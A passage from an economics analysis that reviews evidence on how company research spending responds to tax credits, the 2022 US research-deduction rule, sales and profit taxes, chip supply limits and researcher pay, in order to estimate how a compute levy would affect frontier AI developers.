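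*Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (Guceri and Liu, 2019) used tax filings to compare changes in research spending at medium-sized companies and at larger ones that gained little from the reform. It estimated an elasticity of about 1.6, or roughly one extra pound of research per pound of tax forgone. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studied the same reform by comparing companies just under the new limit with companies just over it, which should be alike in almost everything except their tax relief. It estimated an elasticity of 4.1. The companies under the limit also took out more patents, as did other firms working on similar technology, and the effects lasted up to seven years. The rise in patents is a good sign that the extra research was real.

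Two careful studies of the same reform produced estimates of 1.6 and 4.1. Guceri's 2018 study, which used research surveys rather than tax returns, produced a much lower estimate than either. The high estimate probably partly reflects a shortage of cash. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues present evidence that the companies they studied were more likely than others to have trouble raising money, and a tax refund helps such companies pay for projects they already wanted to do. The choice of data probably matters too. Surveys include firms that do research but never claim the relief, which dilutes the measured effect. Tax returns miss those firms, but they may also include ordinary costs that companies have relabelled as research, a problem for any subsidy.

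The Canadian evidence comes from even smaller firms. In 2004 Canada let some firms claim a more generous credit on a larger amount of research, and paid it in cash to firms that owed too little tax to use it. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe studied 7,239 firms with average revenue of about $1.2 million. Their estimates imply an elasticity between 0.7 and 4.6, a range so wide that it shows little more than that small firms respond.

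Some studies of individual firms give lower estimates. Rao and Simcoe's table also lists 0.4 for 2,782 French firms, 0.6 to 0.8 for about 150 Dutch firms and 0.95 for 3,400 Japanese manufacturers. Large estimates may also be over-represented because journals publish striking results more readily. Fornaro describes a 2016 analysis by Dimos and colleagues that pooled 52 firm-level studies of public support for research, including grants, and corrected for this bias. They concluded that public money did not displace private research but increased it only slightly.

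### Why comparisons of countries give about 0.5

Economists who compare countries usually find an elasticity near 0.5. They calculate how each country's tax rules would affect a typical firm's user cost of research each year, then check how national research spending moved with it. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen did this in 2002 for 1979 to 1997, and Thomson did it in 2017 for individual industries. When such studies allow firms to adjust gradually, the elasticity is 0.1 to 0.5 at first and 0.3 to 1 in the long run.

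Chang (2012) compared American states, using changes in federal tax law that altered the value of state credits, and estimated an average elasticity of 2.0, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9. State estimates may well overstate the response of the whole country, because a state's research can grow when a company moves a laboratory there from another state.

Appelt and colleagues studied why the two kinds of study disagree. Governments keep firms' research and tax records confidential, so the team wrote a computer program that national experts ran on their own country's records, sending back only averages. The records cover about 35,000 firms a year from 2000 to 2021 in 19 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each average covers firms of similar size in one industry and country.

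The program calculated each firm's after-tax cost of one more dollar of research, allowing for caps, thresholds and special rates. To avoid the problem described above, the team also recalculated that cost each year, holding the firm's earlier spending fixed, and used only the changes caused by new laws. They then compared each group's research with its own past research and with that of similar firms abroad in the same year.

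The main results come from 14 of the 19 countries. Eleven had tax incentives and usable tax records: Australia, Belgium, Czechia, France, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. Germany, Israel and Switzerland had no incentive in those years and serve as a comparison. The team had no tax records for the other five (Austria, Chile, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom), so it used them only to check the results. The United States is not in the sample.

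The team got an elasticity of 0.42, close to the older cross-country figure, when it used the traditional method of treating each industry as one typical firm. Splitting each industry by firm size raised the estimate to 0.54, because small firms now counted as much as large ones. Modelling the tax rules for each real firm raised it to 0.60. Accounting for firms that never claimed the relief raised it the most, to 0.98.

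Fewer than half of eligible firms claim research tax credits. The share ranged from 80 percent of medium and large firms in France to 10 percent of small and medium ones in New Zealand, where the scheme had just started. Some firms don't know about the relief, and others decide that it isn't worth the paperwork and the risk of an audit. Suppose a credit cuts the cost of research by 20 percent for firms that claim it, half of firms claim it, and total research rises by 10 percent. Dividing 10 by 20 gives an elasticity of 0.5, but the average cost fell by only 10 percent, so the true elasticity is 1. Earlier cross-country studies ignored the firms that don't claim, and Appelt and colleagues estimate that this lowered their elasticity estimates by about 40 percent.

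A levy is compulsory, so firms face the full official rate. The elasticities corrected for unclaimed tax relief are therefore the right ones for estimating its effect.

### Large firms and research-heavy firms

Firm size explains the rest. The team estimated an elasticity of 1.46 for small firms with relatively few research staff. The elasticity was 0.23 lower for medium-sized firms, 0.94 lower for large firms (those with at least 250 employees) and 0.41 lower for research-intensive firms. A firm counts as research-intensive if it belongs to a group whose share of research staff is above the median for its country and size. Subtracting these differences from 1.46 gives the last column of this table. The shares in the table are for 2019 or the nearest year available.

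| Size (employees) | Research intensity | Share of firms | Share of research spending | Share of tax relief | Cost elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49) | Lower | 29% | 4% | 7% | 1.46 |
| Small (10–49) | Higher | 29% | 8% | 14% | 1.05 |
| Medium (50–249) | Lower | 17% | 6% | 9% | 1.23 |
| Medium (50–249) | Higher | 14% | 14% | 19% | 0.82 |
| Large (250 or more) | Lower | 6% | 16% | 16% | 0.53 |
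| Large (250 or more) | Higher | 6% | 53% | 36% | 0.12 |

The same six elasticities give a high or a low average depending on how they are weighted. If every firm counts equally, as in most firm-level studies, the average is about 1.1. If every dollar of research counts equally, as in national statistics, it is a little under 0.5, because about 6 percent of firms do more than half of the research and barely respond to its cost. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees did 88 percent of business research in 2020, compared with about 70 percent here. With the American share, and the same elasticities and mix of research-intensive firms within each size group, the dollar-weighted average would be about 0.3.

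The paper's introduction gives larger gaps, 1.1 for large firms and 0.8 for research-intensive ones. These cannot be right, because subtracting both from 1.5 leaves a negative number, which would mean that large, research-intensive firms do noticeably less research when it gets cheaper. The paper's regression table has the smaller gaps, and so does the appendix to the later American Economic Association version, where Appelt and colleagues report the same three main coefficients. Rao and Simcoe's survey lists 0.5 for large firms in this study, but that figure is for large firms that are less research-intensive.

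Slower adjustment by large firms does not explain the gap. When the team allowed for gradual adjustment, they still estimated long-run elasticities of about 0.8 to 1.2 for small and medium-sized firms, while the estimates for large firms had the wrong sign and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Research grants do not explain the gap either, since controlling for them changed little.

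A more likely reason is that small firms are short of cash. Banks lend more willingly against a machine than against a scientist's salary, so a small firm may have to pay for research out of its own income, and tax relief adds to that income. This fits the finding by Appelt and colleagues that firm size mattered for spending on salaries and materials but not for spending on machines and buildings. Groups of younger firms also responded more. The big AI developers raise money easily, so a credit would not help them in this way.

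Combining the coefficients gives an elasticity of about 1.2 for research spending on machines and buildings at large, research-intensive firms, compared with almost zero for salaries and materials. The margin of error is wide, and machines and buildings made up only about a tenth of research spending in the data. But the result is a reason to doubt that AI developers are unresponsive, because a frontier developer spends most of its research money on compute. If it buys its own chips, that looks like spending on machines. If it rents them, the spending would normally appear in research surveys with salaries and materials, even though the cloud company is buying machines on its behalf.

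### How much research a dollar of tax relief buys

Governments usually want to know how much extra research they get for each dollar of tax they give up. Suppose a firm spends $100 on research and the government pays 20 percent of it, so the firm pays $80. If the credit rises to 21 percent, the firm's cost for the same research falls to $79, or by 1.25 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, research rises by 0.625 percent, to about $100.63, and the government's bill rises from $20 to $21.13. The government pays $1.13 more for 63 cents of extra research, or about 55 cents per dollar, because most of the extra money goes to research that the firm would have done anyway.

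In general, if *e* is the elasticity and *s* is the share of research that the credit pays for, each extra dollar of relief produces

$$\frac{e}{1 - s(1 - e)}$$

dollars of extra research. With a 20 percent credit, that is 56 cents for an elasticity of 0.5, $1.67 for an elasticity of 2 and $2.50 for an elasticity of 4. The World Bank also gives 56 cents for the typical cross-country estimate. An elasticity of exactly 1 always produces a dollar for a dollar, however generous the credit. The formula assumes that the credit covers all research at the same rate. A credit that covers only increases can cost the government less.

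With a 20 percent credit and the elasticities in the table, a dollar of relief produces about $1.34 of research at small firms with few research staff and about 14 cents at large, research-intensive ones. The average across the firms that receive the relief is about 65 cents. Appelt and colleagues, who calculate this separately for each country, give 60 cents in one passage and 66 in another. Their country figures range from 35 to 80 cents. Norway and Sweden, which cap the amount of research each firm can claim for, are near the top of that range, and Czechia, Belgium and Slovakia, which have no cap, are near the bottom.

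The American credit has no such cap either, and corporations with receipts above $250 million claim more than 85 percent of it, according to Rao and Simcoe. If these elasticities apply, it would add relatively little research per dollar of credit. It could still be worth the money, because research also benefits other companies and the public, so a government may reasonably pay more than a dollar for each extra dollar of research.

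All of these figures measure research spending, some of which may go to higher pay. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that when the supply of scientists is limited, a subsidy raises their wages instead of producing more research. If so, the amount of research responds less than these figures suggest.

### What to assume for the largest research companies

Appelt and colleagues have the only estimates here that separate large, research-heavy firms from other firms. Their estimate for large, research-heavy firms, 0.12, is not very stable. It falls to −0.06, effectively zero, when they let the effect of research intensity differ between small and large firms. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one country at a time, which gave −0.13 without Portugal and 0.41 without Italy. For all large firms together they estimate 0.31, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to about 0.7.

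The true number may be higher, for three reasons. Appelt and colleagues had to assume that every firm made enough profit to use its tax relief. Some did not, so their research costs fell by less than the calculation assumes, and they responded more strongly to each percent fall in cost than the estimate suggests. The early estimates for American multinationals were also above 1. Finally, Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček (2025), in *The Bang for the Buck*, fitted a model of economic growth to data on listed companies and concluded that ignoring the differences between firms makes research incentives look much less effective than they are. Their result depends heavily on the model, though, while Appelt and colleagues observed what firms did after real changes in the law.

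The larger worry is that none of these firms is much like a frontier developer. The OECD data count a company with 250 staff as large. Even in the group that spent the most, firms averaged about $244 million a year on research, in 2005 dollars. The developer in the running example spends $22 billion a year on research compute alone, which is more than 50 times as much after allowing for inflation. The data include no American tax records, and the existing American estimates are from the 1980s and early 1990s. In countries that cap their relief, a very large firm gets no relief on an extra dollar of research, so its behaviour there is little evidence of how it would respond to uncapped relief.

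A reasonable working range for the elasticity of very large, research-heavy firms is 0.1 to 0.5, with 1 as a high case. The bottom of the range is roughly the direct estimate for such firms. The top is the usual cross-country figure, which is also about what Appelt and colleagues found for large firms that do less research. The high case reflects the old consensus, the early work on American multinationals and the result for machines and buildings. Elasticities of 2 or 4 apply to small companies that are short of cash.

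The placeholder of 0.5 in the running example is therefore at the top of the ordinary range. If developers react to a levy as they would to losing a credit, then at the bottom of the range the 10 percent levy would cut research by only 0.7 percent and cause a delay of about a day instead of a week.

The same range applies to the Treasury rule on rented computers. Letting the developer claim the credit on all of its research compute would cost the government $1.8 billion a year and produce between $0.2 billion and $0.9 billion of extra research, or about $1.9 billion in the high case.

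## What happened when research became more expensive

Almost all of these estimates come from governments making research cheaper, whereas a levy would make it more expensive. Companies might not respond equally in both directions. A company can close a laboratory faster than it can build one, so a tax might reduce research by more than an equal credit raises it. But managers might instead protect research from a tax by cutting other spending. Governments rarely make research much more expensive, because most want more of it, but the United States did so in 2022, more or less by accident.

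### Six tax years to deduct one year's research

Congress included the rule in its 2017 tax law, to start in 2022. The projected revenue helped pay for that law's tax cuts. Many companies expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect, but Congress did not do so until 2025. While the rule was in effect, a company could deduct only 10 percent of its American research spending in the year it spent the money, 20 percent in each of the next four years, and the last 10 percent in the sixth. Deductions for research abroad were spread over 15 years.

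The rule delayed the company's deductions without reducing their total. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) calculates the cost of this delay for the average company in its sample, which spends $304 million a year on research. If the company can deduct that spending immediately, it saves $63.8 million in tax at once, at a 21 percent tax rate. Under the rule, the same savings are worth $53.0 million today, at an interest rate of 8 percent. The after-tax cost of the research rises from $240 million to $251 million, or 4.5 percent.

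That figure depends heavily on the interest rate. The cost would rise by 2.4 percent at a rate of 4 percent, and by 7.4 percent at the 15 percent that investors in a risky young company might expect. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 2.5 percent is near the bottom of that range, partly because it also includes the change to the research credit.

The effect on cash was much larger than the effect on price. In the first year, the average company's tax saving fell from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, so it owed about $57 million more. If it kept spending $304 million a year on research, its yearly tax bill would return to the old level by the sixth year. By then it would have paid about $160 million more in total, which is more than half of one year's research budget, and it would get that money back only when its research spending fell. Gregory Hayes, the chief executive of the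 defence company Raytheon, called the money "our little loan to the government" and told investors that the rule had cost $1.6 billion in 2022.

Some companies owed tax while losing money. Suppose a company had $100 million of revenue and its only expense was $120 million of research. It could deduct only $12 million in the first year, leaving $88 million of taxable income. Unless it could use old losses, it would owe about $18 million in tax. Fast growth kept deductions low relative to spending. If a company quadrupled its research spending every year, its deductions each year would equal only about 17 percent of that year's spending.

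### Comparing companies by the month their year ends

The rule applied to tax years that began after 31 December 2021. Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year came under it in January 2022, while those whose financial year ends in September, October or November kept the old treatment until late 2022. Cowx and colleagues compared these two groups in a sample of 1,011 American listed companies from 2019 to 2022. They weighted the companies so that the groups matched in size, age, debt, profitability and other traits. Research spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2022.

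Companies under the rule paid an extra 9.6 to 10.9 percent of their profits in tax that year, on top of a usual rate of about 20 percent. Compared with the other group, their research spending fell by 0.6 percent of their assets, or 4.5 percent of their average research spending. The falls were much larger in some groups. The last column of the table divides each fall by the 4.5 percent rise in cost, which gives the elasticity if only the price changed.

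| Companies | Fall in research in the first year | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.0 |
| Most research-intensive third | 11.6% | 2.6 |
| Operating only in the United States | 11.4% | 2.5 |
| Spending more cash than their operations bring in | 14.0% | 3.1 |
| Most short of finance, judged by size and age | 26.1% | 5.8 |
| Easy access to finance | Little or none | Close to 0 |

The average result is less solid than the others. Only about 93 of the companies were in the comparison group. When Cowx and colleagues kept only the calendar-year companies that had reported being affected by the rule, the estimated fall was the same size but no longer statistically significant. In a July 2024 draft, they reported falls only for particular groups.

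The dollar totals are even less reliable. Cowx and colleagues multiply average assets by the 0.6 percent to get a drop of $45.3 million per company, or $41.6 billion for the sample. But $45.3 million is 15 percent of the average company's research spending, not 4.5 percent. The percentages differ because large companies own most of the assets and spend a much smaller share of them on research than small companies do. Applying the 4.5 percent to the average company's research spending would give a drop of about $14 million per company and $13 billion in total.

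Cowx and colleagues found no sign in quarterly spending that companies not yet under the rule rushed research into 2022 while they could still deduct it in full, which would have made the other companies look worse by comparison. Relabelling is harder to rule out. In *American innovation got slammed by the "temporary" end of a key tax*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Lester suggests that companies wanting to keep up their research might move some expenses into other categories. If some had already done so in 2022, part of the fall in reported research spending came from relabelling rather than from doing less research.

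### Price or cash

An elasticity of 5.8 is too high to be a response to price alone, and a shortage of cash explains it better. Before 2022, $100 of research used $79 of a profitable company's cash in the same year. Under the rule it used $97.90, because the company could deduct only $10 that year. A company with a fixed amount of cash for research and no way to borrow more would have had to cut research by 19 percent. The companies short of finance cut theirs by 14 to 26 percent.

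Companies with easy access to finance found the money elsewhere. Companies under the rule, including these, cut share buybacks by about a third and capital spending by almost a fifth compared with the other group. They did not noticeably cut dividends or borrow more. For most companies, lower capital spending means fewer machines and buildings. An AI company that owns its data centres also buys its research compute through capital spending, so a similar cut could slow its research without showing up in the research budget.

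Tax breaks that brought in cash without making research cheaper also suggest that finance matters. In 2004 and 2017, Congress encouraged or required American multinationals to bring home profits they had kept abroad. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* (Mulligan, Baid and Lakdawalla, 2025), a review of mostly American evidence, cites three studies that found no meaningful change in research spending by these companies, most of which already had enough money. The review also cites work on drug companies that did more research when they had more cash.

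Tax changes can affect research through companies' borrowing. The 2017 law also limited how much interest companies could deduct. *When Tax Shields Shrink* (Chen, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) found that the affected companies went on to produce fewer and less valuable patents than other companies. The limit reduced innovation more by leading them to pay down debt than by raising their tax bills.

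*Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) reports that six in ten small and medium-sized British companies said they had cut research since the tax authority, HMRC, cracked down on fraudulent claims for research tax relief. This is weak evidence, since companies that want the relief back have a reason to report harm, but it fits the pattern of small companies responding most.

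A levy on compute that made research 7 percent more expensive would also raise the cash needed for the same work by 7 percent. The 2022 rule raised the price by 4.5 percent but raised the cash needed in the first year by 24 percent. The falls of 11 to 26 percent in the table are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a levy, even on companies short of money.

### After Congress restored the deduction

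Companies can again deduct the cost of American research immediately in tax years that began after 31 December 2024, according to *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?* (Britton, 2025). No study appears to have measured the effect yet. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) notes that AI-related research is surging for other reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The fiscal-year method could work again, since a company whose year ends in September had to wait until October 2025 for the change.

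The same problem affects the evidence people cited when they asked Congress to restore expensing. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours expensing, reports that business research grew by 7.9 percent a year from 2018 to 2022 and by 1.7 percent after expensing ended. ITIF itself calls this a correlation. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. The slowdown of about 6 percentage points is larger than the 4.5 percent fall Cowx and colleagues estimated, so other causes probably contributed.

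### Taxes on sales

With a tax on sales, such as the token tax, the government takes part of a company's revenue but shares none of its costs, as it would under a profits tax. The closest American precedent is the excise tax on medical devices, which charged manufacturers and importers 2.3 percent of their sales from 2013 to 2015. Congress then suspended the tax and repealed it in 2019. A company that earned a 10 percent profit on its sales and could not raise its prices would have lost 23 percent of its profit.

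In a 2018 study, the economist Daeyong Lee estimated that the 2.3 percent medical device tax reduced research spending by about $34 million per company. This seems too high, because a company would need almost $1.5 billion of taxable sales to owe $34 million, and most device makers are far smaller. Some companies may have cut research by more than they paid in tax because they expected the tax to last. But the tax was low and in force for only three years, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else happening in the industry.

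Drug research offers better evidence on expected revenue, because the number of potential patients changes for reasons that drug companies don't control. In 2004 Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used shifts in the age of the American population, which predictably change the market for drugs such as heart medicines and contraceptives. They found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. In 2015 Pierre Dubois and co-authors, using newer data and methods, estimated that a 1 percent larger market led to only 0.23 percent more new drugs. They estimated that each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

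Those two estimates imply that a 3 percent tax on AI revenue would reduce innovation by 12 percent or 0.7 percent. The lower one is the safer guide. When one kind of drug becomes more profitable, companies can move researchers to it from other kinds, which makes the response look larger than it would be if the whole industry gained or lost revenue at once. A tax on all AI companies would leave them fewer places to move their researchers.

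### Taxes on profits

In theory, a tax on profits should not discourage research that companies can deduct immediately. Most studies nevertheless find that companies innovate less when corporate tax rates are higher. Atanassov and Liu (2020) offer an explanation in *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?* Investors must leave managers and engineers enough of the profit to make a risky new project more attractive than routine work. Tax shrinks the profit to be divided, so some projects that would otherwise pay enough for both groups no longer do. Tax also takes cash that companies would otherwise spend on research.

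Atanassov and Liu studied 8,013 listed companies from 1988 to 2006. In that period, eight states cut their corporate tax rate by at least 1 percentage point and ten raised it by at least 1 point. The average change was 1.5 points. Three years after a cut, companies that did most of their business in the state that made it produced 0.63 more patents a year than similar companies elsewhere, and after four years they produced 0.79 more. Companies averaged 5.1 patents a year, so the gain was 12 to 15 percent.

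That is a very large response to a small saving, since the cuts reduced companies' state tax bills by only about 0.6 percent of their pre-tax profits on average. Part of the gain probably came from other states. When a neighbouring state cut its tax, companies' patents received fewer citations (a common measure of patent quality), and the loss was more than half as large as the gain from a cut in their own state. A national levy on AI would have smaller effects if much of this response came from people and money moving between states.

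Ufuk Akcigit and co-authors followed American inventors through the twentieth century. Mulligan and colleagues report that when the corporate tax rate rose by 1 percent, inventors who worked for companies produced 0.49 fewer patents each, with no change in average quality. Taken literally, that would be an enormous drop, since most inventors have only a few patents. The number looks more like an elasticity, meaning that patents fall by about half a percent when the share of profit a company keeps falls by 1 percent. It would then match the placeholder of 0.5 in the running example.

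Studies of federal taxes have found modest effects. According to the same review, Cloyne and co-authors estimated from tax changes between 1950 and 2019 that a 1 percent cut in corporate income taxes raises research by a peak of 1.1 percent after four years, and that the gain is gone after ten. Kalcheva and co-authors found in 2020 that the 2017 tax law had reduced research by 0.2 to 1.5 percent at the average company, even though it cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. Mulligan and colleagues attribute the fall to the limit on research deductions, but that limit did not start until 2022, so it could explain the fall only if companies were already planning for it.

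### Increases compared with cuts

Economists who study state taxes disagree about whether increases and cuts have equal effects. Mukherjee and co-authors found in 2017 that research spending fell by 4.3 percent after state tax increases but did not change after cuts. They suggested that companies find it easier to lay off inventors than to hire them. Atanassov and Liu found that both increases and cuts had effects, and in most of their tests cuts affected patent citations about twice as much as increases did.

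Mukherjee and co-authors counted every tax change, including small and short-lived ones, and assigned each company to the state of its headquarters. Atanassov and Liu counted only large, lasting changes and assigned each company to the state its annual reports mention most, which differs from the headquarters state for 36 percent of companies. When Atanassov and Liu repeated the other team's analysis with their own choice of state, neither increases nor cuts had a significant effect on the number of patents. They also tested the explanation about layoffs, which implies that tax increases should do less damage where the law makes it harder to fire people, but found that increases did more damage there. The results depend so much on how economists define a company's location that the state studies can't settle whether increases matter more than cuts.

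Cowx and colleagues point to a study by Zwick and Mahon of the opposite policy, in which Congress let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Investment rose by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, similar to the 11.6 percent fall among research-intensive companies. According to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, small companies and those short of finance respond most to faster deductions. These companies also responded most to slower deductions.

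Estimates for research credits are also similar. When every company counts equally, as in Cowx and colleagues, the 2022 rule implies an elasticity of about 1.0, while the credit estimates of Appelt and colleagues average about 1.1. In both cases the companies with the easiest access to money barely changed their research. The match is partly luck, since the first figure could range from 0.6 to 1.9 depending on the interest rate, but nothing here suggests that large companies respond much more to cost increases than to subsidies.

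The study covers only the rule's first year, 2022, when many companies were waiting for Congress to repeal it. Over half of research spending typically goes on the wages of scientists and engineers, whom companies are slow to lay off over a tax they expect to disappear. Companies might cut more if they believed a levy was permanent. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 for very large companies is still a reasonable starting point for a levy, but the high case of 1 becomes more plausible if companies expect the tax to last.

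## Whether the estimates carry over to frontier AI developers

The range of 0.1 to 0.5 is based mostly on manufacturers and other established companies, which could usually buy more laboratory equipment. Frontier AI developers in 2026 compete for a limited supply of chips and a small number of experienced researchers, so a levy or credit may affect the earnings of chip sellers and researchers more than the amount of research. Memory chips also became much more expensive in 2026, and the largest buyers told investors how they responded, which provides a check on the range.

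### Who pays when chips are scarce

The calculations so far assumed that cloud companies pass on a levy in full. That is reasonable if chip makers can produce as many chips as buyers want at the current cost. If their factories are already full, they have the same number of chips to sell with or without the levy. They would accept a lower price after tax rather than leave chips unsold, so buyers would pay only part of the levy.

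The split depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, $e_d$, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises 1 percent. The supply elasticity, $e_s$, is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price they receive rises 1 percent. For a small levy on all chips, each 1 percent of levy lowers the quantity by

$$\frac{e_d \times e_s}{e_d + e_s}$$

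percent. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.25, that is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.2. A 10 percent levy would cut chip sales by 2 percent instead of 10. Buyers would pay 2 percent more and sellers would receive about 8 percent less. In the running example, the levy would then raise the user cost of research by 1.4 percent instead of 7 percent. With the placeholder elasticity of 0.5, capability research would fall by 0.7 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

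Supply does look tight. In April, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company expected to be short of GPUs (the chips that do most AI processing), ordinary processors and storage through at least 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). By August, the big technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google (Shilov 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*).

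Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries*, found that much of the benefit of subsidies for buying equipment went to the equipment makers and their workers. Much of the burden of a levy would probably likewise fall on suppliers, such as chip makers, memory makers and cloud companies.

If sellers have been rationing chips and charging less than buyers would pay, a levy could leave sales unchanged. Suppose a cloud company charges $100 for compute that its customers value at $130 and turns some of them away. A 10 percent levy would raise the price to $110, but the company would still sell all its compute, and customers would pay the whole levy.

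Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an essay in an economics newsletter, takes the opposite view of who pays. It argues that investors supply capital such as data centres elastically, so a compute tax would not stay with the owners but would lower workers' wages and raise costs for drug companies, weather forecasters and everyone else who uses computing. This is the better description over a long enough period, since chip makers can build more factories. With a supply elasticity of 2, the formula gives 0.67 instead of 0.2. A levy on all chips would therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one after several years, but a levy that everyone expected to be temporary might never have the larger effect.

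A levy on research compute alone mostly avoids this limit, because a developer can move chips from experiments to serving customers. The owner of the chips then does not have to lower the price to keep them busy, so research falls by the full amount the elasticity implies. But the developer needs customers for the extra compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's prospectus states that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, which suggests that many customers would take more at current prices. The filing also warns that the company could end up with leased infrastructure that does not suit its needs, and Gan gives compute built for training as a possible example.

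If customers would buy more only at lower prices, the effect on research would be smaller. Suppose the developer has a fixed stock of chips, uses 55 percent of it for research, as in Gan's split, and faces a customer demand elasticity of 1. Moving 1 percent of the research chips to customers gives them about 1.2 percent more compute, which the developer can sell only by cutting its price about 1.2 percent. The supply elasticity for research compute is then about 0.8. With a research elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives 0.3, still nearly twice the 0.17 for a levy on all chips with a supply elasticity of 0.25.

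### Researchers' pay

Staff make up about 30 percent of the cost of research in the running example, and training a good AI researcher takes longer than building a chip factory. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data to test how American wages respond when government pays for more research than existing scientists can easily supply. Most research spending goes to salaries. Federal spending raised those salaries significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose fields are close to defence. Because of this, conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay scientists more, which reduced their research.

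With that correction, an elasticity of 0.5 would be between 0.33 and 0.38. The correction is rough here, because Goolsbee studied direct government spending, and frontier developers spend most of their research money on compute. Fornaro describes a 2008 study by Wolff and Reinthaler, which found that subsidies in OECD countries raised research spending by more than research employment. Higher pay is a likely explanation. According to *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr 2025), a single company also has to offer higher pay to attract more inventors, and the largest employers have the most power to hold pay down by hiring fewer of them.

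Developers have offered AI researchers very high pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though this was a rival's account of a few unusual offers. Anthropic's accounts are firmer evidence of the scale of spending on staff. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026 for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. That is more than two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for all of Anthropic's staff and other costs in 2025.

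When pay is this far above what researchers could earn outside AI, developers can lower it without losing many people to other industries. If every developer faced a levy, they would probably pass part of it on to researchers through lower future offers, so the number of researchers would fall by less than spending on them. A credit would instead raise pay.

### What the largest buyers did when memory became expensive

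Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all raised their planned capital spending for 2026, which covers data centres and the equipment inside them, while memory prices were rising. The figures in the table are from Fitzgerald, and the reasons are the ones the companies gave.

| Company | January plan | July plan | October plan | Reason for spending more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | Memory prices |
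| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | Demand |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | Component prices and capacity for later years |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | Partly component prices |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | |

Amazon's change is the easiest to interpret. In July the company raised its 2026 capital spending plan by about $20 billion, or 10 percent, and attributed the whole increase to memory prices (Chen 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). That would mean Amazon was paying 10 percent more for the same equipment, an elasticity of zero. But it might have bought more if memory had stayed cheap.

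As a rough comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its 2026 capital spending plan by about 8 percent in the same month to meet demand, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet's 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026). If Amazon's demand was growing as fast, higher memory prices cancelled 8 percent growth in its purchases, and its elasticity was about 0.8. But Alphabet presumably paid more for memory too. If so, its own demand grew by less than 8 percent, and 0.8 is too high. On this comparison, Amazon's elasticity could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

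Microsoft's figures also suggest a weak response. In April Hood attributed $25 billion of the company's $190 billion budget to more expensive memory and other components. At the earlier prices, the same equipment would have cost $165 billion, so prices had risen by about 15 percent. Analysts had expected a budget of $152 billion on average, so Microsoft planned to buy more equipment than they had expected, even at the higher prices. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, which may explain why Fitzgerald's totals are lower.

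Investors objected when Meta added $10 billion to both ends of its spending range in April, and its shares fell by more than 6 percent in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has since raised the bottom of the range twice more. Its obligations for future data-centre leases also grew from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

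Most of the growth in spending had little to do with prices. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Even if everything they bought had become 15 percent more expensive, they would still have bought about 60 percent more. A 15 percent price rise would lower purchases by about 1.4 percent with an elasticity of 0.1, and by 13 percent with an elasticity of 1. Either effect could go unnoticed during such a boom. An elasticity of 4, which some studies found for small British companies, would have cut purchases by more than 40 percent, which is hard to believe.

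These figures may also understate the response to a levy. Memory probably became expensive partly because these companies were buying so much of it. When demand pushes prices up, purchases rise with them, and buyers look indifferent to cost even if they aren't. A levy would raise prices without any increase in demand.

Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a premium in the third quarter. This is more direct evidence, because the company had to decide whether extra compute was worth a high price. The purchase made up about half of its compute spending for the quarter. It was the main reason Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

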